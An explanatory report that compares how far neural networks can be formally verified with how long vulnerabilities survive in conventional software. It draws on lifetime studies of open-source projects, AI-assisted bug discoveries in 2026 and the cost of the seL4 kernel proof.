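# How far learned systems can be verified, compared with how long flaws persist in software

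## What does it mean to verify a system?

In computer science, verifying a system means proving that it meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Testing, which is weaker but much more common, means running the system on chosen inputs and examining the outputs. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces the idea of proving programs correct to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a small routine for computing factorials always stops and gives the right number. Turing had written about machines that learn a year earlier, but the two lines of work had almost no contact until recently. Proof therefore has a much longer history with programs that people write than with learned systems, such as image classifiers and language models. The behaviour of a learned system comes largely from numbers, called weights,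 that a training process has found.

### A function that must stay inside its list

A short function in the language C shows what the terms mean. It is slightly shortened from *CWE-125*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. The function receives a list, its length and an index, and should return the element at that index.

```
int get(int *list, int len, int index) {
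    if (index < len)
        return list[index];
    printf("%d", list[index]);
    return -1;
}
```

C numbers the elements from 0, so a list of five has positions 0 to 4. The specification requires that the function never read memory outside the list, whatever index the caller passes. The function violates this because it compares the index only with the upper limit, so an index of −1 gets through and the program reads whatever is in memory just before the list. This is a flaw, meaning any property of a system that makes it behave in unintended ways. If an adversary can choose the index, the flaw is also a vulnerability, because that memory may hold cryptographic keys or personal data. Heartbleed, a famous bug from 2014, was a similar flaw. The software used a length without checking that it matched the data, and sent back memory from beyond the end of the data. Publicly recorded vulnerabilities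 usually have a CVE number, an identifier in a shared register.

MITRE corrects the function by adding the lower limit to the condition. The function has another flaw, which the catalogue's explanation does not mention. The line for invalid indexes prints `list[index]`, so it reads outside the list whenever the condition rejects an index. If that line stays, an index of −1 still causes a read outside the list, even with the corrected condition.

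Tests could easily miss all of this. Calls with 0, 2 and 4 on a list of five return the right elements. A call with 7 will usually return −1, the expected error value, after the stray read. With 32-bit integers there are 2⁶⁴ pairs of length and index, too many to test. A proof goes by cases instead. Where the condition holds, the read is safe only if the index is also at least 0. Nothing guarantees that, and −1 is a counterexample, an input that the specification covers but for which the code violates it. If the lower limit is added and the print line deleted, a proof covering every pair takes two steps. The first branch reads only between 0 and `len` − 1, and the other branch reads nothing.

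They do rest on an assumption that a C function cannot check, namely that `len` is the length of the list. Such an assumption is called a precondition, and the property that must hold when it is met is called a postcondition. Assumptions can fail without anyone noticing. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) describes such a failure in binary search, the standard way of finding an item in a sorted list by repeated halving. A well-known textbook had proved a version correct and then tested it. One line adds two positions and halves the sum. When the sum exceeds 2³¹ − 1, the largest number the variable can hold, it wraps round to a negative value and the program indexes outside the list. The proof had assumed that integers could be arbitrarily large. The flaw appears only in lists of roughly a billion elements or more, which were inconceivable in the 1980s, and it went undetected for two decades. In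 2008 a reader pointed out that Bloch's first replacement line for C was not guaranteed to work either.

Programs that search for proofs, called verifiers, can fail in two ways. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved; one that passed the function above would be unsound. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question it accepts; one that could only ever respond to the repaired function with a warning, a false alarm, would be incomplete. Urban and Miné (2021) explain in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* that, by Rice's theorem, no automatic procedure can decide for every program whether it is correct. The designer of a tool for ordinary code must therefore give up full automation, accept only some programs, or give up completeness. They treat soundness as the one property all formal methods must provide, while admitting that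 in practice it often holds only for an idealised version of the programming language.

### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a program too, of a very uniform kind. Each of its nodes takes in some numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and passes the sum through a simple function. The commonest choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero:

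output = max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A node with one input, a weight of 2 and a constant of 1 outputs 7 for the input 3 and 0 for the input −4, because negative results are replaced with 0. Nodes form layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A network that reads handwritten digits takes 784 brightness values, one for each pixel of a 28 by 28 image, and produces ten scores, one for each digit. Its answer is the digit with the largest score.

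Training finds the weights. It starts from random values and a set of examples with correct labels. A loss function measures how far the network's answer to each example is from the label. Calculus then gives the gradient, the direction in which the average loss L rises fastest as the weights θ change, and the training program moves all the weights a small step η the other way:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

It repeats this, usually on small random batches of examples, until the loss is low enough. The engineers choose the examples, the loss and the arrangement of the layers, but not the weights.

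Ordinary training thus lowers the average error on the training examples but does not guarantee how the network behaves on inputs very close to them. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that a deliberate change to an image, too small for a person to see, could arbitrarily alter the network's prediction. The paper called the altered inputs adversarial examples. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a network that labels a picture of a panda correctly but mislabels a second picture that looks identical to the human eye.

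Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed adversarial examples to the linear nature of networks, whereas earlier explanations had blamed their nonlinearity. Suppose a node has 784 inputs and each changes by only 0.01, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. If the weights average 0.1 in size, these invisible changes together move the node's sum by 784 × 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.78. Ways of training against such attacks exist, but Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, still consider the problem unresolved and say it could lead a car's vision unit to miss pedestrians.

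Adversarial examples suggest a specification. Take an image c and a small distance ε, the perturbation radius. The network f is locally robust at c if

for every x with |xᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ ε at each pixel i, f gives x the same label as c.

This has the same form as the rule about the list. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) states the general problem as whether every input that meets a given condition produces an output that meets another. Trying every case is even less feasible than it was for the list. If brightness runs in steps of 1/255 and ε is 8/255, each pixel can take up to 17 values, so a small digit image of 784 pixels has up to 17⁷⁸⁴ neighbours, a number with 965 digits.

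Local robustness guarantees only that the network's label stays the same under small changes to a single image, and that label may be wrong. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) targets global robustness, which compares the network's outputs on two inputs without fixing a reference image, but most existing work considers only local robustness. A bound on how much each pixel can change also doesn't cover a rotated image, which can look much the same as the original even when many of its pixels differ greatly.

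### Where written code and trained weights differ

Programmers can trace a flaw in code to a specific place. In binary search it was one line, and in the list function it was a missing comparison and a careless print statement. Once they find it, the cause is plain and the repair is short. A trained network has no comparable place to look. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) explains that the design of such a system determines how it learns but not what it will learn. When a network mislabels the altered panda, every multiplication in it has worked as intended, and the error comes from the weights jointly. There is also evidence that the cause isn't specific to one set of weights. The adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* often fooled other networks too, including ones with a different number of layers or different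 training data.

Specifications for ordinary programs and learned systems differ just as much. Urban and Miné describe the absence of run-time errors, such as reading outside a list, as a specification that the programming language supplies implicitly, so a tool can look for violations without being told what the code is for. "Recognise a pedestrian" has no ready-made specification. The rule "for every image that shows a pedestrian, the answer is pedestrian" depends on a condition that nobody can define in terms of pixels. Albarghouthi remarks that people use deep learning for such tasks precisely because they cannot define them mathematically. "Be harmless", as a demand on a language model, is vaguer still, and *Trustworthy AI* (2020) allows that some desired properties, including ethics, may be impossible to formalise. Engineers can still specify partial properties, and they wrote nine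 for an experimental aircraft collision-avoidance network. One is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. They could write these properties because the network's inputs are distances, angles and speeds, each of which has a meaning on its own, unlike a single pixel.

Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, concede that programmers of conventional software almost never see textbook formal specifications, and that most of the specifications they do have are informal, partial or unwritten. They argue that programmers can still, in principle, write one on demand. A program that computes taxes is right or wrong for each taxpayer, and nobody would accept a program that was right for only 98% of them. For an image classifier, 98% accuracy may be a good result, and a single wrong answer is not a bug in the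 same sense.

Code can also be verified one module at a time. Once someone has proved that the list function stays inside any list when given the list's true length, they only need to check that the rest of the program passes the true length. This works because each module has its own contract. The layers of a network have no such contracts, since nobody can state what the 40th number leaving the third layer ought to be. Whole networks also combine badly. Kästner and colleagues retell a case from earlier research on a captioning system built from three trained parts, which detected objects, wrote candidate sentences and ranked them. Given a picture of a teddy bear, the system wrote that the bear sat on a computer, though the picture showed no computer. When the researchers replaced the detector's output with perfectly correct output, the caption got worse and mentioned a person who was not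 there. In a tax program, a correct repair to one module may expose an old bug in another, but it should not make the whole program less correct. Ordinary software also has unforeseen interactions, such as call forwarding and call waiting competing for the same telephone call, so this difference is one of degree, though a large one.

Networks are easier to verify than ordinary software in one respect, because whoever holds the weights knows every operation that will take place and in what order the data flow. Albarghouthi points out that a network has no loops of unknown length. Even a recurrent network, which handles a text piece by piece, repeats itself only as many times as the length of its input requires. A network also has no pointers, so the flaw in the list function can arise only in the software that runs the network, not in its mathematics. In a network of ReLU nodes, each node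 is either on or off, and once every node's state is fixed, the whole network is a linear formula. With k nodes there are at most 2ᵏ patterns, so a procedure can always answer a question about local robustness in finite time, and Rice's theorem does not rule this out. But with 300 nodes 2ᵏ is already about 10⁹⁰, so the procedure may take too long to be useful. A language model that writes text does bring back a loop, because each fragment it produces becomes part of its next input.

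The arithmetic is also not quite as transparent as it looks. Proofs usually treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers round. Binary search failed because of the same kind of gap between the numbers in the proof and the numbers in the machine. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) had to rule on counterexamples that were valid by one calculation but fell just short by another. They re-ran each one in a fixed software environment and put those that met the output condition only to within 0.0001 in a separate category.

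### Two claims

Serious flaws survive in software for years, even though programmers can read the code, trace a flaw to its line and check the code against at least part of a specification. None of these aids exist for weights, so flaws in learned systems could plausibly last longer, but that isn't a safe inference. How long a flaw lasts also depends on how many people look for it and how quickly a repair reaches users. A developer can replace all of a model's weights at once, while old code may stay in place for decades. But replacing the weights may not remove the flaw if new networks inherit the adversarial examples of old ones. Only measured lifetimes for both kinds of system can settle this, and for learned systems it isn't obvious what to count.

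The other claim is that verification lags deployment. In 2020, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* described formal verification methods for machine learning as "still in their infancy", with most of the properties that would make a system dependable still unspecified. Six years later, Ladner and colleagues write that learned systems are spreading through recommendation, computer vision and autonomous driving largely without formal guarantees, and that verifying them "remains an open problem". Researchers who build verifiers have some reason to stress the gap, though they are also the people best placed to see it. Most ordinary software also went into use without a proof, so a lag alone would not set learned systems apart. The claim becomes informative only when the lag is measured, by establishing which learned systems are in use, what anyone has proved about those systems rather than smaller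 ones, and whether the gap is shrinking.

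## How long do flaws survive in ordinary software?

A programmer introduces a vulnerability, someone finds it, the developers publish a fix, and the people who run the software install the fix. Years can pass between any two of these steps. A vulnerability's code lifetime is the time from the change that introduced it to the change that fixed it. Researchers can measure this for open-source projects, whose history is public, and a large study found an average of about four years. That average covers only flaws that people had found. In 2026, searches with AI models found much older flaws, including one about 27 years old, in some of the most closely examined software in the world.

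### Dating a flaw from its repair

The end of a code lifetime is easy to date because projects record their repairs. The start is harder to date because programmers don't mark the changes that introduce vulnerabilities. Open-source projects store every change, or commit, in a version control system such as git, and the command `git blame` shows which commit last altered each line. Researchers therefore work backwards from the lines changed in a repair to earlier commits, one of which probably introduced the flaw.

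In 2017 Frank Li and Vern Paxson took the latest of these commits, which gives a minimum age. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, took a weighted average of the dates instead:

estimated date = (b₁d₁ + … + bₙdₙ) / (b₁ + … + bₙ)

Here dᵢ is the date of commit i and bᵢ is the number of times the command returns it. If a repair touches three lines from 2010 and one from 2014, the estimate is 2011. The method skips comments, blank lines and tests. If a repair only adds code, the method uses the neighbouring lines.

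The team checked the method on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose introducing commits developers or researchers had already identified, 885 of them in Linux, 226 in the browser Chromium and 60 in the Apache web server. Their true mean lifetime was 1,248 days. The weighted average was 117 days too high, while Li and Paxson's minimum was 347 days too low. Individual estimates had a standard deviation of about 930 days, too large to give a usable age for any single flaw. But overestimates and underestimates were fairly balanced and largely cancel in a mean, so the method does give a usable average for a project. A mean over 100 vulnerabilities should be right to within about 176 days, and one over 20 to within 395.

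Alexopoulos and colleagues applied it to 11 open-source projects, all written mainly in C or C++, with 11,959 CVEs between them. They linked 5,914 of the CVEs to a repair but obtained a lifetime for only 5,436, partly because the method ignores repairs outside C and C++ files.

### From two years to nearly nine

The results differ widely between projects:

| Project | What it does | Mean lifetime (days) | Median (days) |
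|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | web browser | 758 | 585 |
| FFmpeg | video and audio processing | 1,092 | 846 |
| Firefox | web browser | 1,339 | 1,082 |
| Linux | operating system kernel | 1,733 | 1,364 |
| Qemu | virtual machines | 1,744 | 1,554 |
| Wireshark | network analysis | 1,834 | 1,475 |
| Apache httpd | web server | 1,900 | 1,576 |
| PostgreSQL | database | 2,337 | 2,140 |
| OpenSSL | encryption | 2,602 | 2,509 |
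| PHP | web programming language | 2,872 | 2,676 |
| Tcpdump | network capture | 3,169 | 3,236 |

The mean lifetime across all vulnerabilities is 1,501 days, or 4.1 years, and the median is 1,078 days. Linux, Firefox and Chromium account for about three quarters of the cases, so the overall mean mostly reflects those three projects. If every project counts equally, the mean rises to 1,943 days, or 5.3 years.

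Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the average lifetime of a project's vulnerabilities closely follows the average age of its code, so the table does not rank developers by how careful they are. Vulnerabilities in constantly rewritten code have short lifetimes partly because a flaw cannot be older than the code that contains it. Alexopoulos and colleagues suggest, only as a hypothesis, comparing projects by the gap between vulnerability lifetime and code age instead.

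How long a flaw lasts seems to depend less on the kind of mistake than on the project. In the pooled data, mean lifetimes ranged from about 1,350 days for failures to check input to 1,760 for violations of standard coding practice, such as infinite loops. Within each of Linux, Chromium and Firefox, there was no statistically significant difference between types. The pooled difference arose because projects that fix flaws slowly have a different mix of mistakes from projects that fix them quickly.

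### A constant rate of discovery

An exponential distribution describes the pooled lifetimes well. With x in days, its density is

f(x) = (1/1501) e^(−x/1501)

and the share of flaws that last longer than x days is

S(x) = e^(−x/1501)

Setting S(x) to one half gives a half-life of 1,501 × ln 2, or about 1,041 days, by which time half of the flaws have been fixed. About 30% remain after five years (1,826 days) and about 9% after ten years. These figures cover only the flaws that someone eventually found and fixed.

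An exponential distribution implies a constant rate of discovery. Each remaining flaw has a chance of about 1 in 1,501 of being fixed on any day, or about 22% over a year. Under this model, a flaw that has survived eight years of audits is as likely to be fixed in the coming year as one added last week. A project that adds 100 such flaws a year would eventually contain roughly 410 undiscovered flaws at any one time.

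The fit is excellent up to about 4,200 days, and Alexopoulos and colleagues consider it good up to about 5,000, which covers 98% of their data. Beyond that the formula fails, predicting that 3.6% of flaws last more than 5,000 days when about 2% in the data do, and very few last more than 6,000. They attribute this to the age of the code, since a 15-year-old project cannot have a 20-year-old vulnerability. The shortage of very old flaws therefore doesn't show that developers had found them all.

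The model also fits single projects less well than the pooled data. In an exponential distribution, the median is 69% of the mean. The ratio is 72% for the pooled data but higher in all 11 projects, from 77% in Chromium to slightly over 100% in Tcpdump. Under the model, OpenSSL's median would be about 1,800 days, but the measured median is 2,509. Mixing fast projects with slow ones stretches the distribution, which probably explains some of the close overall fit. The constant rate is therefore a poor basis for predictions about one project, though it is a convenient approximation for a large collection of software.

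### Why repaired flaws are getting older

The mean lifetime of the vulnerabilities that developers fixed in a given year rose by about 43 days per year. The rise is clear in Chromium, Linux and Apache, and less certain in Qemu, OpenSSL, PHP and PostgreSQL, which have fewer cases. Firefox, Wireshark, Tcpdump and FFmpeg have no particular trend.

Alexopoulos and colleagues considered two explanations for why the vulnerabilities being repaired were getting older. The optimistic explanation is that programmers now introduce fewer vulnerabilities than they fix, so most of those left are old. The pessimistic one is that programmers introduce them at least as fast as before, and the repaired flaws are older simply because the code is older. The team thought the pessimistic explanation more likely, because a fall in new vulnerabilities should have changed the shape of the age distribution, which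 stayed exponential while its mean grew.

The exponential model shows how the pessimistic explanation works. Suppose new flaws arrive at a steady rate and developers find them at the constant rate above. When the project is five years old, the flaws they fix have a mean age of 2.0 years, because none can be older than five. The mean is 3.1 years at ten years and 4.0 at twenty. It doubles even though the programmers and testers have become no better or worse. "Pessimistic" therefore means no sign of improvement, not that the code is deteriorating.

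The exponential shape is weaker evidence than the paper suggests, though. If the number of new flaws fell by a fixed percentage every year, the ages of the repaired flaws would still follow an exponential curve, but with a longer mean. We would expect an exponential curve under either explanation, so the shape cannot show which one is correct.

Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that vulnerable code was on average younger than code in general, and that the gap was widening in Chromium. They took this to indicate that some old parts of a code base may mature until they have hardly any vulnerabilities left. They considered the objection that people might not be looking for vulnerabilities in old code, but thought it unlikely that searchers treat old and very old code so differently.

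Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Modern fuzzers became common in open-source projects around 2016. To look for an effect on lifetimes, the team compared memory errors in Linux, the natural targets of fuzzing, with all other vulnerabilities from 2011 to 2020. The two trends did not differ noticeably. Neither showed the pattern the team had expected, in which lifetimes would rise at first as fuzzers found old flaws, then fall as they caught new ones early.

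One reason may be that nobody finishes fuzzing a large system. Andrey Konovalov reported a batch of flaws in Linux's USB drivers in 2017 and another in 2019, and a different group then found more with a new technique. The data also leave out many of the bugs that fuzzers find. Developers had fixed over 3,000 Linux bugs found by the fuzzer syzkaller, but most of these never received a CVE number, some because they were fixed before the next release. The study therefore shows that years of fuzzing had not visibly shortened the lifetimes of the vulnerabilities that reached users, but it doesn't show that fuzzing is useless.

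### Flaws that nobody has found yet

All data on how long flaws last are censored, meaning they leave out flaws that nobody has discovered yet. The missing flaws include the ones that will last longest, so average lifetimes calculated from repaired flaws tend to be too low.

The bias can be large. If the number of new flaws grows at a rate g, and developers find each one at a constant rate λ, the number of repaired flaws of age x falls as e^(−(λ + g)x) rather than e^(−λx). Young flaws are overrepresented because more flaws were introduced recently. With growth of 10% a year, an observed mean of 4.1 years would correspond to a true mean of nearly seven. Alexopoulos and colleagues did not correct for this. They reviewed earlier research on whether discoveries slow down as software ages, which found that the rate may not fall, and that where it does, people may just be searching less.

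Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, found a mean lifetime of 2.1 years and a median of 0.7, much shorter than the mean of 4.7 years that Alexopoulos and colleagues had found for Linux. Linux developers often add a "Fixes:" tag to a repair, naming the commit that caused the problem, so Qu did not need to estimate the starting date. She collected 125,183 pairs of commits from 2005 to early January 2026.

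The two studies count different things. Qu calls all her records vulnerabilities, but only 158 have a CVE number and most are ordinary bugs. Users are likely to notice a driver that crashes, whereas a vulnerability may have no effect until someone attacks it. The tag also appears in only about 28% of the commits that mention a fix, those in which a developer traced the cause.

Qu's lifetimes don't fit a constant rate of discovery either. With a mean lifetime of 2.1 years, a constant rate would give a median of 1.5 years and leave 0.9% of bugs unfixed after ten years. She found a median of 0.7 years and 4.2% unfixed after ten. Developers fix most bugs within months, but those they miss early can last for many years. In August 2006, a developer repairing a deadlock in the kernel's network filter accidentally created a memory leak. It lasted 19 years, and reproducing it required running a test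 script in a loop for about 20 minutes. Race conditions, which depend on the exact timing of events, took an average of 5.1 years to fix, compared with 2.2 years for uses of a null pointer. This is a larger difference between bug types than Alexopoulos and colleagues found in Linux, though Qu classified bugs by keywords in commit messages.

Qu's most encouraging claim is that developers now catch bugs much faster. In her data, none of the bugs from 2010 were fixed within a year, compared with 54% of those from 2018 and 69% of those from 2022. She warns that average lifetimes are censored for recent bugs, because a bug from 2022 cannot yet have lasted ten years, and offers the share found within a year as the fairer comparison.

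That share is censored too, because it counts only the bugs found so far. Of the 11,090 known bugs from 2022, developers fixed about 7,650, or 69%, within a year. If another 3,000 come to light over the next decade, the share will fall to 54%, the figure for 2018. The zero for 2010 is suspicious for another reason. Kernel developers must have fixed some of that year's bugs quickly, but they probably seldom used the tag then, so those fixes left no record. A fair test would give every year's bugs the same time to surface, for instance by counting only those found within three years. Better tools have plausibly sped up discovery, but these percentages don't measure by how much.

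### Old flaws found in 2026

In 2026, AI models began to search old code on a large scale and found some of the flaws that had gone undetected. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic described what the company's new language model had found within about a month. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security.

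The flaw was in code from 1998 that lets a computer acknowledge separate ranges of the data it has received. The code checked that the end of a range was within the permitted limits but did not check the start, much like the list function that compared an index only with its upper limit. This was harmless by itself. But the numbers are 32 bits long and wrap around, so an attacker could pick a start so far away that the program treated it as both lower than one value and higher than another. The program then deleted the only entry in a list, tried to attach a new entry to it, and crashed. Anyone who could connect to the machine could trigger the crash. The search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

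A flaw's age depends on when you start counting. The same model found a flaw in FFmpeg that stems from a mistake made in 2003 but became a vulnerability only in 2010, when developers reorganised the code. Carlini and colleagues therefore call it 16 years old, though it is 23 by the broader definition of a flaw.

AISLE, a security company, reported that its automated analyser had found all 12 of the vulnerabilities OpenSSL announced in January 2026. By the company's own dating, some went back to 1998. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* lists one of the 12 as affecting only version 3.4 and later, so not all of them were old.

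The five vulnerabilities known as nginx2root also differ in age. They affect the web server nginx, which serves about 30% of the websites whose server software is identifiable, according to iTnews' *Nginx servers rootable through critical flaws, unpatched Linux kernel bug*. ITPro's *AI discovers another decade-old security flaw* gives an age of ten years, which is right for the main flaw, present in every release since version 1.9.5 in 2015. Hacktron's *nginx2root*, which draws on advisories from the company that maintains nginx, traces two of the others to the much older versions 0.5.33 and 0.6.18, and the remaining two to the more recent 1.19.7 and 1.25.0.

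Reports disagree even more about the age of PHP2Shell, a pair of vulnerabilities that PHP's developers fixed in October 2026. Both let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in. When a request uses up its memory, PHP jumps to its clean-up routine, which may work on half-built data or leave old data behind for the next request. ITPro puts the age at almost 15 years and Infobae at 22, while Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* refers to a two-year-old bug.

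These figures measure different intervals. The 22 years run from July 2004, when the researcher Stefan Esser first warned of the danger. The two years run from 2024, when the PHP Foundation learned of the underlying flaw but could not find a way to exploit or fix it. ITPro's figure is closest to a code lifetime. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell* reports that independent analysis traced the earliest affected code to PHP 5.4.0, released in 2012. Dmytro, in *PHP2Shell*, attributes this finding to the internet company Cloudflare. The code lifetime is therefore about 14½ years. It could be longer, because PHP has not published the full range of affected versions and at least one hosting company also wrote a fix for version 5.3.

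Such reports favour spectacular cases, so the ages they give are a poor guide to the average. A search by Microsoft is more useful because it includes an average. ITPro reports that one researcher and an intern spent three months scanning parts of the Linux kernel with an unreleased auditing product and reported 59 bugs. The bugs' mean age was over eight years, and three were more than 20 years old.

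If new flaws arrived steadily and developers found them at a constant rate, the hidden flaws in a code base would have the same mean age as the ones being fixed. Flaws fixed in Linux had a mean age of 4.7 years, so Microsoft's bugs are much older than expected under these assumptions. The sample is small, and Microsoft may have chosen old parts of the kernel. But the result is consistent with Qu's finding that flaws which escape early discovery tend to last. It also makes the idea that code matures less convincing, because some old code had apparently seemed clean when the available methods could not find its flaws.

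The rate of discovery also changes when the searchers change. According to Cybernews' *Massive vulnerabilities found in NGINX*, the security company Xint counted two new vulnerabilities on nginx's advisory list in 2025 and 26 in 2026, even before nginx2root. A surge in discoveries of old flaws will raise the average lifetimes that researchers calculate from repairs in 2026, even though the code is getting cleaner. Alexopoulos and colleagues had expected fuzzing to cause such a surge, followed by a decline. Whether a decline follows this time depends partly on how many old flaws are left.

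### How many are left?

A test by the security company Forescout allows a rough estimate for one kind of software. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* describes how the company used Claude models and conventional scanners to examine 10 TCP/IP stacks, which devices use to communicate over a network. The system produced 312 distinct candidates, and the researchers confirmed 99 vulnerabilities after testing and review. Of these, 66 were new and 33 were among 82 known vulnerabilities that Forescout used for comparison.

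Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and fishing again. If a third of the second catch carries marks, the first catch probably contained about a third of all the fish. Here the 82 known vulnerabilities are the marked fish, and they make up 33 of the 99 in the later catch. The estimated total is

82 × 99 / 33 = 246

The two searches together found 148 different vulnerabilities. By our own calculation from Forescout's counts, that would leave roughly 100 undiscovered. Chance alone could move the estimated total by about 50 in either direction.

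The method assumes that the two searches are independent and that every flaw is equally easy to find, but neither assumption holds. Forescout built its 32 scanning rules from the records of earlier investigations, so the system was more likely to find flaws like the known ones, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The system was also good at finding memory errors in code that handles network traffic, but worse at finding mistakes in logic or design. If human researchers have the same weakness, both searches have missed many of those mistakes, and the true total is even higher.

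Another problem pushes the estimate the other way. The method needs both searches to cover the same software, but earlier researchers had studied only seven of the 10 stacks. New flaws in the other three could not have been among the 82. If, say, 20 of the 66 new flaws were in those three, the estimate for the seven familiar stacks would fall to 82 × 79 / 33, or 196. The errors do not cancel predictably, so 246 indicates the order of magnitude at best.

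Evidence from other searches is mixed on how much the findings of two searchers overlap. Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the security company used models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and that one of its executives said the models tend to find different kinds of vulnerability. But iTnews reports that five teams independently found the same two nginx flaws. This agreement could mean that few serious flaws of that sort remain, or only that the teams used similar tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Critical Vulnerabilities Found in NGINX* notes that some of the teams had used AI models and worked with OpenAI. More searching can reduce the number of remaining flaws, but only a proof could show that there are none of a given kind.

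### From discovery to repair, and from repair to users

When automated tools find flaws quickly, the delay moves to validating and repairing them. Forescout's automated analysis took about 10 hours and the validation about 80. In April 2026 Carlini and colleagues wrote that developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities their model had found. The figure is low partly because the search was only weeks old and Anthropic had people check the most severe reports before sending them on. The checks are partly meant to avoid flooding the developers, who have to understand each report, write a repair and make sure that it breaks nothing else.

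PHP's developers had known about the weakness behind PHP2Shell for two years. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* reports that they did not at first consider it urgent and disagreed about how to fix it without breaking other people's extensions. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. After researchers showed that an attack was possible, the fix took about two months because it required major changes to PHP's engine. ITPro reports that PostgreSQL's developers postponed a release by three weeks to fit in the bug fixes, whose number had risen by 86% over the previous version.

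Some repairs do not work the first time. Qu describes a check that had been missing from the Linux network filter since January 2020. A developer noticed the omission in January 2024 and added a check, though he hadn't managed to make the code crash. A year later a security researcher found a way around the new check, and the developers had to repair the code again.

A code lifetime ends when the repair enters the code base, but users stay exposed until they install it. For nginx they must also restart the program, since reloading its settings leaves the old version running. Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Technology Institute, which trains security specialists, told Help Net Security (*NGINX2Root*, 2026) that large organisations would probably not manage to update every copy before attacks began. For PHP2Shell, Hacktron's timeline records an attempted attack even before the repair came out,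 on 17 October 2026, four days earlier.

Many PHP users had no official update to install. According to Tom's Hardware, 73% of installations run versions that the project no longer supports. PHP's developers published minimal repairs for versions 7.4 to 8.1, in source code only, and nothing for older ones. OVHcloud's *php2shell* describes how the hosting company wrote its own repairs for versions 5.3 to 7.3 and installed them on some 5,000 servers. Customers of a large host can get such repairs without doing anything, but someone who runs an old version on a private server has to find a supplier of repairs or move to a newer version, which may mean rewriting the website.

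The situation is worst for devices with built-in software. Hal Pomeranz, a forensics expert quoted in Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), expects that many embedded copies of PHP will never receive the repair. TCP/IP stacks are in printers, industrial controllers and hospital infusion pumps, which their owners cannot easily take out of service. Forescout also examined the software of a discontinued wireless access point and found seven vulnerabilities specific to the device, including an administrator password that the owner cannot change. The manufacturer had gone out of business, so nobody was left to write a repair. Flaws like these may last as long as the device does, and studies that measure lifetimes from repairs will never include them.

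## What has proof achieved for ordinary software?

Proof has removed whole classes of flaws from a few small, important programs, but it has been too expensive for most software projects. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines. A kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so a single flaw in it can undermine everything else on the machine. Researchers who searched hard for bugs in verified programs found some, almost all in code or assumptions that the proofs did not cover. In 2026 language models write some of these proofs, which reduces the labour, but people still have to check that the proofs establish the right properties.

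### How a program proof works

A program proof needs a specification, a model of the machine, and a trusted program that checks the reasoning. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) specified their kernel by writing a simplified version of it in 4,900 lines of formal logic. This specification defines what every request from a program does, but not how the kernel does it. The model of the machine gives each C statement an exact meaning. Where the team did not model a device in detail, they let its part of the machine change arbitrarily, so that the proof assumed as little as possible.

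They then proved that the C code refines the specification, meaning that the code never does anything the specification rules out. Let s be a state of the C program and σ a state of the specification, and let R(σ, s) hold when the two match. The proof must show, for every step of the C code from s to s′, that

if R(σ, s), then there is a σ′ such that σ → σ′ and R(σ′, s′).

If the two match at the start, they will then match after every step, however long the kernel runs.

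Suppose the specification keeps waiting programs in a list, while the C code keeps them in a chain of records that each point to the next and the previous one. Adding a program is one step in the specification but several pointer changes in C. The proof has to show that the chain still matches the list afterwards, which is true only if the chain was intact before. "The chain is intact" is an invariant, a property every operation must preserve. Any kernel operation could in principle damage the chain, so the team had to check all of them. They proved over 150 invariants, which took most of the effort.

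The proof is written in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that accepts a step only if it follows by the rules of logic. Isabelle can also export a finished proof to a small separate checker, so someone who doubts the 200,000 lines of proof doesn't have to read them but does have to trust the checker.

### What the seL4 proof cost

The seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years to design and write. Proving it correct took about 20, of which 9 went into tools that other projects could reuse and 11 into seL4 itself. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) puts the total cost at $362 per line of code. That is cheap for high-assurance software. The rule of thumb for one demanding security certificate is $1,000 per line, and the certificate provides much weaker evidence.

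Before the main work of proving the C code began, student projects and a port to another processor had uncovered 16 defects. The proof uncovered 144 more, so ordinary use had found only a tenth of the defects now known, though the kernel was new and had few users. Many of the 144 were typos or misreadings of the specification, but these mistakes could often crash the kernel or open a security hole. An earlier stage of the proof, which compared two levels of specification, had led to some 500 changes, about half of which corrected bugs in the design.

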